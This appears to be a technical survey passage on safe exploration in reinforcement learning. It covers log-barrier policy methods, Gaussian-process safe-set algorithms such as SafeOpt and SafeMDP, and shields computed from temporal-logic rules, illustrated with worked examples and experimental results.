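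$$\frac{u}{2g + \sqrt{M u}}$$

long. The smoothness constant $M$ limits how fast the slope itself can change. As long as the estimates hold, the step uses at most half the slack. With $u = 1$, $g = 2$ and $M = 100$ the limit is 0.071, nearly three times the 0.025 from the first example. The earlier rule assumed that the cost might rise at its maximum rate anywhere, while this one takes advantage of places where the cost is fairly flat.

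The safety theorem assumes a starting point with positive slack, a known bound on $M$ and noise of known size. If the agent takes $T$ steps with $m$ constraints and each error bar fails with probability at most $\delta/(mT)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy in the sequence is safe.

If the low estimate of the slack reaches zero, so does the permitted step length, and the agent stays safe but can no longer update its policy. Usmanova and colleagues therefore also assume that near the limit there is always a single direction in which the cost of every nearly violated constraint falls at a rate of at least $\ell$. The barrier then keeps the slack above a fixed fraction of $\eta$. Without this assumption, the slack can shrink to the order of $e^{-1/\eta}$, which is about two billionths for $\eta = 0.05$.

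The agent needs more runs to learn safely when its slack is small. An error of $e$ in a slack of $u$ changes the barrier's push by an amount proportional to $\eta e/u^2$. Near the limit, $u$ is about as small as $\eta$, so the agent has to measure its slack to within about $\eta^2$, which takes on the order of $1/\eta^4$ runs for every step. For the robot, measuring a slack of 1 to within 10% takes the 35,000 runs mentioned above. Measuring a slack of 0.05 to within 10% takes about 14 million, or 26 years at one minute per run.

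In total, LB-SGD needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^7$ measurements to reach a point where the slopes balance to within $\varepsilon$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes ten million times as many measurements. Usmanova and colleagues attribute a factor of $1/\varepsilon^3$ to safety, because an algorithm without constraints can reach such a point with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$. LB-SGD takes little computation. On a test problem with four parameters, it took 0.8 seconds, while a method that builds a statistical model of the objective took 213 seconds.

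### From a balanced point to the best safe policy

A point where the slopes balance may be only locally best. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply LB-SGD to CMDPs and prove that the final policy is close to the best safe policy overall under two further assumptions: the policy stays random enough to keep trying different actions, and the adjustable policies can represent good behaviour well enough. Whatever these policies cannot represent adds an error that more data will not remove.

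With high probability, every policy in the sequence is safe. The number of samples is of order $1/\varepsilon^6$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ for an earlier policy-gradient method that guarantees zero violation only on average. However, the full bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-(10+12m)}$, where $m$ is the number of constraints. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is $10^{22}$ with one constraint and $10^{34}$ with two.

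The experiment used a 6-by-6 grid with two forbidden strips and a discount factor of only 0.7. LB-SGD ran 3,000 trajectories per update, or 12 million over 4,000 updates. It remained safe and finished about 0.02 from the limit, while a primal-dual method designed to make the last policy safe was still 0.5 away. A simpler barrier method with a fixed, hand-tuned step was also safe and learned faster. The advantage of LB-SGD was that its step needed no hand-tuning, whereas too large a step made the other two methods unsafe.

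Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge in an appendix that approximation errors can still occasionally lead to an unsafe policy. When this happens, their code returns to an earlier policy, collects more samples and takes a smaller step. This is sensible, but the agent has already run the unsafe policy by then.

### When the test policies also have to be safe

Some agents cannot observe rewards or costs. For example, a company that trains a chatbot may have only people's judgments of which of two answers is more helpful, or whether an answer is acceptable. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the log barrier to this setting with a method called ZO-LBPG. "Zeroth-order" means that the method estimates slopes only by comparing the results of nearby policies.

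Each update has three stages:

1. The agent runs its current policy, and evaluators judge whether each result meets each safety requirement. A known formula turns the share of positive answers into an estimate of slack. With the usual logistic formula, 60% positive answers correspond to a slack of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.
2. The agent shifts $\theta$ by a small distance $\mu$ in many random directions and runs each shifted policy. Evaluators compare the results with those of the current policy, which shows how helpfulness and safety change in each direction.
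3. The agent combines these estimates into a barrier gradient and takes a step that uses at most half the estimated slack.

People also see the output of the shifted policies, so these must be safe too. If the current policy has a slack of at least $u$ and the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a shift of $\mu \le u/(2L)$ leaves a slack of at least $u/2$. Usmanova and colleagues use similar reasoning when their agent cannot measure slopes directly, and they reject normally distributed shifts because an occasional very long one could produce an unsafe policy.

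Smaller shifts are safer but harder to learn from, because the agent divides the measured difference by $\mu$, which magnifies the noise. ZO-LBPG reduces the noise by giving both policies in a comparison the same random numbers. Their outputs are then identical until the shift changes an action.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - T\delta$ over $T$ updates, every main policy has a slack of at least $c\eta$ and every shifted policy at least $c\eta/2$, where the constant $c$ depends on the problem. The assumptions include a known safe starting policy, known limits on slopes and curvature, evaluators whose answers follow the known formula, and an escape direction near the limit, as in LB-SGD. With $d$ parameters, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8 + d^5/\varepsilon^7$ judgments. For eight parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 330 billion, ignoring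 constants.

Chen and colleagues tested ZO-LBPG on a random problem with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 constraints, in ten runs of 2,000 updates each. With the less noisy of two settings, it never ran an unsafe policy, and the smallest slack of any shifted policy was 0.052. A primal-dual method was unsafe after 67% of its updates. But ZO-LBPG closed only about 60% of the gap between the starting policy and the best safe policy, while the primal-dual method ended close to the optimum. Each ZO-LBPG run used 1.3 billion simulated judgments.

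They also adjusted eight parameters of a language model with 3 billion weights, using two other models to simulate the evaluators. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no measured violation. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 44% of its policies had negative estimated slack. ZO-LBPG's smallest estimated slack was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so this estimate alone cannot rule out a small violation. For the shifted policies, they reported testing only the average slack at each update.

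### What the agent still has to know

These methods are model-free in the sense that they store no transition probabilities, but their guarantees still depend on facts about the dynamics.

The starting policy clearly depends on the dynamics, because a route is safe only in a particular building. The smoothness constants also depend on them, though less obviously. Suppose the robot again adjusts only $q$, the share of runs on the fast route. Each unit of $q$ adds 3 to the expected cost, so with a slack of 1 the robot may raise $q$ by $1/6$. If the fast route led through the flooded basement and had a cost of 10, each unit would add 9. The same step would then raise the expected cost from 1 to 2.5 and break the limit, so the safe step length depends on where the route leads.

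The agent can avoid this dependence by assuming the worst. No run costs more than 10, so the slope is at most 9, and raising $q$ by $1/18$ is safe in any building. That is half of the one run in nine that the earlier slack calculation allowed. Ni and Kamgarpour have a general version of this bound. If every step's cost is between −1 and 1, then

$$M = \frac{M_g^2 + M_h}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

is large enough for any dynamics. The constants $M_g$ and $M_h$ describe how sharply the policy's log-probabilities change with its parameters, so a designer can compute $M$ without seeing the environment.

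But this worst-case value is usually far larger than necessary. In the small test of ZO-LBPG, where $\gamma = 0.85$ and $M_g = M_h = 1$, the formula gives about 89. Chen and colleagues used 0.5, five times the largest curvature they measured along the training runs. Such measurements are harmless in a simulator, but a real agent would need the constant before it could safely make the runs.

The gap is even wider for the shifted policies. With the theoretical constants for that test, the theorem allows shifts of at most about $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$, but the experiment used shifts of at least 0.05. The lack of safety violations in the experiment is therefore evidence that the method works with measured constants, but it does not demonstrate the theorem.

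Other constants depend on the dynamics and have no worst-case substitute. These are the rate $\ell$ at which the agent can escape from the limit and the distance from the limit within which an escape direction must exist. Ni and Kamgarpour call that distance "generally infeasible" to calculate. The theorem's cap on $\eta$ depends on this distance, and the number of runs it requires per update depends on $\ell$. If the designer guesses either value wrongly, the agent may collect too few runs for the guarantee to apply.

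### Where small steps get stuck

Small policy updates that must each stay safe cannot cross an unsafe region. Suppose a robot's only parameter is the angle at which it crosses a hall. Both sides of the hall are dry, with a reward of 3 on the left and 9 on the right, but the middle is a deep puddle. A robot that starts on the left would have to pass through unsafe angles to reach the right, so it stays on the left however long it trains. If the policy could instead choose randomly between the two sides, every mixture would be safe, and training could gradually increase the probability of going right.

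A cautious starting policy can also keep the agent from finding better actions. If the policy takes an action only once in a thousand visits, the agent learns little about that action. A softmax policy gives each action a preference score and turns the scores into probabilities. Raising the rare action's score by 0.1 would only increase its probability from 0.1% to 0.11%. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that a softmax policy fails their randomness condition as it approaches always choosing the same action, so its parameters have to stay within a bounded range.

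Wendl and colleagues argue that trust-region and barrier methods scale well but often neglect exploration. The agent learns from whatever its current policy encounters, and nothing directs it towards the parts of the environment it knows least about. These methods therefore often lack a guarantee of finding the best safe policy unless the agent's starting states already cover the environment well.

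## Growing a set of states known to be safe

When the limit is on expected cost, slack lets the delivery robot try an unfamiliar policy on one run in nine. Slack doesn't help under a stepwise constraint, which must hold at every step. If one step into deep water would ruin the robot, it must determine that a place is dry before going there.

Smoothness can provide this knowledge. If the floor under the robot is well above the water and cannot drop steeply, the robot can infer that the next metre is dry. It can start from a few states known to be safe, certify their neighbours, take measurements there, and use those measurements to certify states further out.

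### Safe now, reachable and returnable

A safe set contains states from which a known policy keeps the system within the constraint from then on. The robot can add a new location to its safe set only if the location is dry and can be reached through other safe locations. It can't add a dry platform in the middle of a flooded hall, because every route there crosses water.

The agent must also have a safe way back, which is how Moldovan and Abbeel define safety. By this definition, a dry pit with steep sides is unsafe because the agent can't climb out.

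They also show that a list of safe states is not always enough. Suppose each pass through a certain doorway has a 1% chance of trapping the robot, and its designers accept a total chance of 2%. The robot can then pass through twice but not three times, so the doorway can't be classified as safe or unsafe without counting earlier passes. This problem disappears if each action has only one possible result, or if the agent enters a state only when everything that could happen next is also safe.

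### Certifying cells in a corridor

Suppose the robot is in a corridor one cell wide. Let $g(x)$ be the height of the floor above the water in cell $x$, in metres, so the constraint is $g(x) \ge 0$ at every step. The robot measures 0.6 in cell 0, and its designers know that the height changes by at most $L = 0.2$ per cell. Therefore

$$g(x) \ \ge\ 0.6 - 0.2\,|x|.$$

The lower bounds for the next three cells are 0.4, 0.2 and 0 metres, so one measurement certifies three cells in each direction. The fourth cell could be as much as 0.2 metres under water.

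The next measurement is most useful at the edge of the certified cells. In cell 1 the height is at most 0.8, which could certify cells up to number 5. In cell 3 it could be as high as 1.2, which would certify cells up to number 9. Suppose the robot always drives to the last certified cell on its right:

| Cell measured | Height | Cells newly certified on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1, 2, 3 |
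| 3 | 0.5 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | none |

If cell 7 is under water, the robot was right to stop. But it would also have stopped if the rest of the corridor were 0.1 metres above the water, because the floor may drop by 0.2 metres and the robot couldn't be sure that the next cell was above water.

Measurement errors slow the growth of the safe set. If a reading of 0.6 may be off by up to 0.1, the robot can count on only 0.5 and certifies two cells instead of three. Averaging repeated readings reduces the error. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot needs about four readings to get within 0.1 of the true height with 95% confidence, and about 16 to get within 0.05.

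### SafeOpt: choosing settings without risking a bad one

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turns this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It chooses settings, such as the stimulation pattern of a spinal implant. The agent can switch directly from any setting to any other, so it does not need to plan a safe route to a setting or back. An unknown function $f$ measures how good each setting is, and the agent must never try a setting whose value is below a threshold $h$.

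SafeOpt models $f$ with a Gaussian process. From the measurements so far, this statistical model gives each setting $x$ a predicted value $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near earlier measurements and large far from them. A function called the kernel, which the designers choose in advance, describes how closely the values of nearby settings resemble each other. The agent also needs at least one setting that is known to be safe. It then repeats four steps:

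1. It computes the interval $\mu(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$ for each setting and keeps only the part that lies within all earlier intervals. The ends of what remains are the lower bound $\ell(x)$ and the upper bound $u(x)$.
2. It certifies a new setting $x'$ if some certified setting $x$ satisfies $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
3. It picks out the certified settings that are worth measuring. Some of them, called expanders, would certify a new setting if their value turned out to be as high as $u(x)$. Others might be the best setting found so far.
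4. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting the agent tries is safe. After a finite number of tries, it also finds a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can safely reach. The proof requires a smooth enough $f$, a correct $L$ and intervals with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta),$$

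where $t$ is the number of tries so far, $B$ limits how rough $f$ can be, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about it.

The expanders matter because measuring a setting with a mediocre value may be the only way to reach a much better one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tries the most promising certified setting. They tested both on 100 random functions over a 50 by 50 grid, with 100 different safe starting points for each function. Both methods rarely went below the threshold, but the simpler one sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it skipped unpromising settings at the edge of the certified set.

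Another test of SafeOpt used film ratings from 943 people, with the average rating as the safety threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, while a method without a safety rule fell below it on its fourth. Across all users, SafeOpt did make some unsafe recommendations, though only "very rarely". Real ratings need not follow the model that the theorem assumes.

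### SafeMDP: finding a route there and back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to agents that have to travel between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the transitions and learns only which states are safe. It assumes that each action leads to one known next state, so it would not work for a robot whose wheels slip unpredictably. It has no reward to maximise and is designed to explore as much as it safely can.

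SafeMDP starts from a small set of safe states among which the agent can move freely. A single state is enough if the agent can stay there. In each round, the agent

1. certifies states as SafeOpt does, using the lower bounds and $L$,
2. keeps those that it can reach in one move from its previous safe set and from which it can return to that set through certified states,
3. picks the most uncertain expander,
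4. drives there by the shortest safe route and takes a measurement.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has explored everything it can safely reach, up to an accuracy of $\varepsilon$. Because the transitions are known, checking whether the agent can get back is an ordinary route-finding problem. Moldovan and Abbeel's version, with uncertain transitions, is NP-hard.

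Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on real height data from Mars, on an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but a move counts as safe only if it climbs no more than 0.47 metres per metre, a slope of 25 degrees. The transition model treats the terrain as flat, so every move succeeds in the model, and steepness affects only the safety values.

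The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. Each part of the method turned out to be necessary:

- Without the check for a way back, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety values, it drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
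- Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

However, the experiment used much narrower intervals than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2, which puts the lower bound 1.4 standard deviations below the prediction. Even if the model is right, the true value of a given state falls below this bound about 8% of the time. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ set to only 1, the theorem would put the bound 488 standard deviations below the prediction by round 525, and the rover would have certified far fewer states as safe, if any.

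### Learning the dynamics inside a region of attraction

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent knows the transitions. Instead, the agent has an approximate model of the dynamics, for example from textbook physics, and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors. The paper still assumes that the true dynamics are deterministic.

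Their safe set is a region of attraction: under the current policy, a system that starts in the region never leaves it and eventually settles at a target state. To verify this, they use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If $v$ decreases at every step from every state where $0 < v(x) \le c$, a system that starts in the region $v(x) \le c$ never leaves it, just as a ball that only rolls downhill never leaves its bowl.

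Suppose a cart is at distance $x$ from its target. The approximate model predicts that the current policy will take it to $0.8x$, and this prediction is wrong by at most $0.1x^2$. With $v(x) = x^2$, the function falls even in the worst case if

$$0.8\,|x| + 0.1\,x^2 < |x|, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad |x| < 2.$$

If new data halve the possible error to $0.05x^2$, the certified region grows to $|x| < 4$.

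The agent can also try actions that its policy would not choose, as long as the worst possible next state is still in the region. For example, suppose the cart is at $x = 1$, where the policy takes it to 0.9 at most. An extra push that moves it up to 1 further is safe, because the cart ends up at 1.9 or less and the policy can bring it back. The agent finds the allowed state and action with the most uncertain result, tries that action, updates its model and searches for a policy with a larger region.

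With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated region always lies inside the true one, and no experiment takes the system out of it. This guarantee requires the designers to supply the approximate model, a Lyapunov function, smoothness constants and a policy that already works near the target.

In the experiment, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright once it leaned past a certain angle. The approximate model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and was still inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. But here too the error bars were narrower than in the theory, because Berkenkamp and colleagues set them to two standard deviations, which covers each state separately but not all states at once.

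The method checks the region on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for a pendulum's angle and speed, and $10^{24}$ for a machine with 12 state variables. Wendl and colleagues also object that the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at each time step.

### Experiments that are safe under every remaining model

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) studies which experiments an agent can safely run if it knows only a set of possible dynamics. In most of its results, the agent chooses a starting state and watches what the system does. A starting state is safe if every system that fits the data so far would stay within the limits from there. Each observation rules out some systems, so the set of safe starting states can only grow.

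Suppose a system has one variable and follows $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t$, where $a$ is unknown but lies between −4 and 4, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. For the first one-step experiment, any start within 0.25 of zero is safe. If a start at 0.25 leads to 0.5, then $a = 2$, and any start within 0.5 of zero is now known to be safe for one step.

For a linear system with $n$ variables and exact measurements, one algorithm either learns the dynamics from at most $n$ safe one-step experiments or proves that no safe sequence of experiments can reveal them. In 100 random systems with four variables, four experiments were always enough. If the agent observes the system for longer in each experiment, it typically needs fewer experiments, but fewer starting states are safe because the system has to stay within the limits for longer.

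The agent sometimes has to choose its experiments one at a time. In one of their examples, both variables must stay between 1 and 3, and the possible systems are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a, d \in [1,2], \quad b, c \in [0,1].$$

Only one start, $(1,1)$, is safe under all of them. If the system moves from there to $(1,2)$, the agent learns that $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c + d = 2$, and so knows that other starts, such as $(1.5, 1)$, are also safe. A second experiment from $(1.5, 1)$ determines $c$ and $d$. An agent that had to fix all its experiments in advance could only have repeated $(1,1)$, and would never have learned $c$ and $d$ separately.

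### Stepwise limits with random transitions

In many problems, the same action can lead to different next states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) studies such problems under a limit $\tau$ on the cost of every action. The transition probabilities, rewards and costs are unknown but linear in $d$ known features of the state and action.

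Their agent knows a safe action in every state and the cost of that action. It therefore cannot get trapped, and only its actions can be unsafe, not the states it reaches.

If the cost is known to be linear in the action, the robot doesn't need a smoothness constant. Suppose a robot's cost is a linear function of its speed and never exceeds 1. The limit is 0.5, and driving at 1 metre per second has a cost of 0.2. To find out whether 2 metres per second is safe, the robot can first test a speed between the two. A speed that is a share $\alpha$ of the way from 1 to 2 has a cost of at most $0.2(1-\alpha) + \alpha$, so the robot can safely try $\alpha = 0.375$, or 1.375 metres per second. If the cost there is 0.29, the cost at 2 metres per second must be 0.44, which is within the limit. This is the same slack calculation as before, but every step is safe because the robot blends two actions instead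 of tossing a coin between two policies.

This works only if the intermediate actions exist. Amani and colleagues give an example with just two actions, both safe, in which the agent knows that the worse one is safe but never gets to test the better one. Their main algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, assumes that intermediate actions are always available. A second version avoids this assumption by choosing actions at random, but it limits only the expected cost of each choice, so an individual action may exceed the limit.

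With high probability, neither version ever violates its own limit. Amani and colleagues give a regret bound of order $\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ over $T$ steps, where

$$\kappa = \frac{2H}{\tau - c_0} + 1$$

and $c_0$ is the highest cost of any known safe action. For ten-step episodes and a slack of 0.3, $\kappa$ is about 68, which is roughly the factor by which safety increases the bound. An agent that doesn't know the cost of its safe actions can measure it first. For a million episodes and the same slack, this takes between about 2,500 and 9,800 tries in each state at each step.

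SLUCB-QVI had no violations in simulations with five features and 10,000 three-step episodes, averaged over 20 runs. An algorithm that only subtracted a penalty for cost from its reward violated the limit, and a larger penalty reduced both its violations and its reward. The width of SLUCB-QVI's error bars was a tuning parameter, so these simulations do not test the settings in the theorem.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) also allows for unsafe states, so an action that is harmless now may lead to a state with no safe action. The paper assumes that the agent knows one safe way through the episode, including every state it might pass through and the safety values along it, but not that it knows a safe action in every state.

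The agent works backwards from the last step, certifying an action only if every state the action could lead to has a certified action. It therefore needs a complete list of the states that each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. Shi and colleagues explain that without this list no safe algorithm can have sublinear regret. The agent would never try the best action if it wrongly believed that action could lead to an unsafe state, such as a flooded room, and it would eventually enter an unsafe state that was missing from the list.

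Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, has zero violation and a regret of order $dH^3\sqrt{dK}/\Delta_c$ over $K$ episodes, where $\Delta_c$ is a parameter of the safety constraint. They also prove that any safe algorithm has a regret of at least order $\max\{dH\sqrt{K},\, H/\Delta_c^2\}$ on some problem, so some increase in regret as $\Delta_c$ shrinks is unavoidable.

All the methods in the table reach zero violation if their assumptions hold, although with noisy measurements this is true only with high probability.

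| Method | What it knows about transitions | What it needs to start | What stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues, SafeMDP | everything | a few safe states | every state visited |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | an approximate model | a policy that works near the target, and a Lyapunov function | every state visited |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | a set of possible dynamics | at least one start that is safe under all of them | every state in each experiment |
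| Amani and colleagues, SLUCB-QVI | linear in known features | a safe action in every state | the cost of every action |
| Amani and colleagues, randomised version | linear in known features | a safe action in every state | the expected cost at every step |
| Shi and colleagues, LSVI-NEW | linear in known features, with a list of possible next states | one safe way through the episode | every transition |

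### Avoiding the grid

More recent work tries to use safe sets without listing their members. Wendl and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Prajapat and colleagues that, like predictive safety filters, plans a short way ahead at every step and ensures that the agent can always return to a safe state. The plan shows that a state is safe, so the agent doesn't need a grid.

ActSafe, by As and colleagues (2025), guarantees safety throughout training and a near-optimal policy at the end. Wendl and colleagues point out that it may collect little reward during training because it ignores reward when exploring. Their method, SOOPER, also guarantees that regret grows slowly during training. But SOOPER expands a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states. It also limits expected discounted cost, so a single step can still have a high cost.

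### Safe places the agent never finds

Suppose the corridor floor rises out of the water again at cell 9 and stays dry from there on. The robot in the corridor never reaches the far side, just as the robot in the hall could not get past the puddle by small policy updates. The corridor robot also cannot learn that the far side is dry, because no measurement on the near side can certify that any cell beyond the water is safe.

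Sui and colleagues note that no safe algorithm can be expected to find the best setting overall, so in their theorems they compare SafeOpt only with the best setting it can safely reach. A robot that found the best delivery on the near side would have succeeded completely by that standard.

The robot may be unable to reach a region even if nothing unsafe lies in between. This happened on the long stretch of floor 0.1 metres above the water, where every cell was dry but the robot could not certify the next one. More measurements would not help there, but better prior knowledge would. If the designers could show that the floor changes by at most 0.05 metres per cell, a height of 0.1 metres would certify two more cells and the robot could continue. A second safe starting point on the far side would also solve the problem. Liaw and Plaut's impossibility result is an extreme case, in which every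 situation the agent meets is too far from the one it knows for smoothness to rule out disaster.

### When the smoothness constant is wrong

All the certificates in the corridor depend on $L = 0.2$. If the floor can fall by 0.3 per cell, the guarantee no longer holds, because a height of 0.6 in cell 0 allows a height of −0.3 in cell 3, which the robot has certified and is about to visit.

The robot may get no warning that $L$ is too small. If the floor is level at 0.6 in cells 0 to 2 and then drops a step to −0.1 in cell 3, every measurement before the accident is consistent with $L = 0.2$. In general, a finite number of measurements can show that $L$ is too small, but never that it is large enough. Kerbs and stairs are particularly dangerous for these methods, because safety changes abruptly there.

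A larger value of $L$ is safer but slows exploration. With $L = 0.3$, the first measurement certifies two cells in each direction, and with $L = 0.6$ only one. With $L = 0.7$ it certifies none, so the robot never leaves its starting cell.

Sui and colleagues also suggest certifying settings from the Gaussian process intervals alone, without $L$, as Turchetta and colleagues did in their Mars experiment. Safety then depends on the kernel being right rather than on $L$. The kernel's length scale, which was 14.5 metres in that experiment, determines how far a measurement affects predictions around it, and a value that is too large makes the intervals too narrow at places the rover has not visited. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune such parameters to get both safety and good exploration. They could try values that turned out to be unsafe because they were working in simulation, but on Mars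 a wrong value could have meant losing the rover.

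## Shields computed from a model and a safety rule

SafeMDP and similar methods take measurements to find out which states are safe. With a model of what can happen, engineers can instead compute the safe states before training starts. A shield uses the result to block or replace unsafe actions, while the agent learns everything else by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning.

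### From a safety rule to a game

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Frequent switching wears out the valve, so it must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The shield needs two inputs. One is the safety rule, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. Most of the tank's rule is

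$$G(\text{level} > 0)\ \wedge\ G(\text{level} < 100)\ \wedge\ G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

$G$ means "always" and $X$ means "one second later", so the last part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. Another part requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for the same time. The method accepts only rules whose violation can be detected in finite time. "The tank must eventually be full" does not qualify, because no finite record can prove that the tank will never fill.

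The other input is an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that allows everything the real system can do. In the tank's abstraction, 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, nothing flows in while it is closed, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The abstraction contains no probabilities and does not model heating.

The rule and the abstraction together define a game between the agent and the environment. A game state records the water level, the valve position and the time since the valve last moved, which gives 602 states. Each second, the agent chooses a valve position and the environment chooses any flows that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. An algorithm then solves the game backwards:

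1. It lists all states that do not break the rule.
2. It removes every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can force the game off the list.
3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The remaining states form the winning region, which is a safe set. From any of them, the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the flows are.

Suppose the level is 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second. Two litres could flow in and none out, so the algorithm removes this state. It then removes the state with 96 litres and two seconds left, because it could lead to the first. The agent therefore must not open the valve at 94 litres, but it may at 93, because three seconds of full inflow would only bring the level to 99. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres over three seconds, so the agent must not close it below 4 litres.

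The shield permits every action that is certain to lead to a state in the winning region and blocks all others. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks no more than it has to, because each blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction, whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works for a policy that was trained without a shield.

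When a post-posed shield replaces an action, designers have to decide what the agent should learn about the action it chose. They can give that action a penalty or the reward of its replacement. In both cases the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The agent can also rank several actions. The shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one, and the agent learns about all the rejected ones at once.

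Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*. The shields for the first three took at most about two seconds to compute. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In *Seaquest* the agent learned from screen images, but the shield used only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers. It enforced two rules about surfacing without changing the agent's performance. In the grid worlds the abstraction was exact, so those tests do not show what happens when a shield relies on a wrong abstraction.

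### Safe from the first step, if the abstraction is right

OptPess-LP had to run its known safe policy hundreds of millions of times before its confidence intervals were narrow enough to try another. A shield needs no data from the agent, so it works from the first step of the first episode, as long as the system starts in the winning region. Its guarantee applies to every step of every run, not only to an expected cost, and has no failure probability $\delta$.

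The abstraction contains all the prior knowledge. It may leave out most of the dynamics, such as how likely each flow is or how the heater works, but it must include every move the environment can make. If the inlet could really deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. In the game, the agent automatically wins once the environment makes a move that the abstraction excludes, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

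A more cautious abstraction makes the shield block more actions. If the abstraction allows for an inflow of 3 litres per second, the agent can no longer open the valve when the tank holds more than 90 litres. If it also allows for a completely blocked inlet, the winning region is empty, because the tank could run dry from any level.

In the two-building problem, an abstraction that covers both buildings allows for water behind either door. With a limit of zero, the shield would therefore keep the robot in its dock forever unless the designers already knew which building it was in. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some model of this kind unavoidable whenever which actions are safe depends on the state of the environment.

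### When every action carries some risk

If the delivery robot's wheels can slip at any time, every route near water has some risk, and an ordinary shield may block them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. They use a model with probabilities and a model checker, a program that computes exact results for such a model. For each action, it finds the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows action $a$ if

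$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \ \le\ \min_{a'} \text{risk}(a').$$

Here $\delta$ sets how strict the shield is and is not the failure probability. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may take up to twice the risk of the safest action, which means up to 2% if the safest action has a risk of 1%, and up to 60% if it has a risk of 30%. The threshold is relative so that the agent always has at least one allowed action.

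They tested the shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. The model of the ghosts came from watching them in small mazes, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. For the largest maze, computing it took five and a half hours. These are the results over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
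|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

A game ends only when the player wins or a ghost catches it, so the player was caught in every game it did not win. Even with the shield, that was about 16% of games in the smallest maze and practically every game in the largest. Ten steps were too few for the player to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse with several forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

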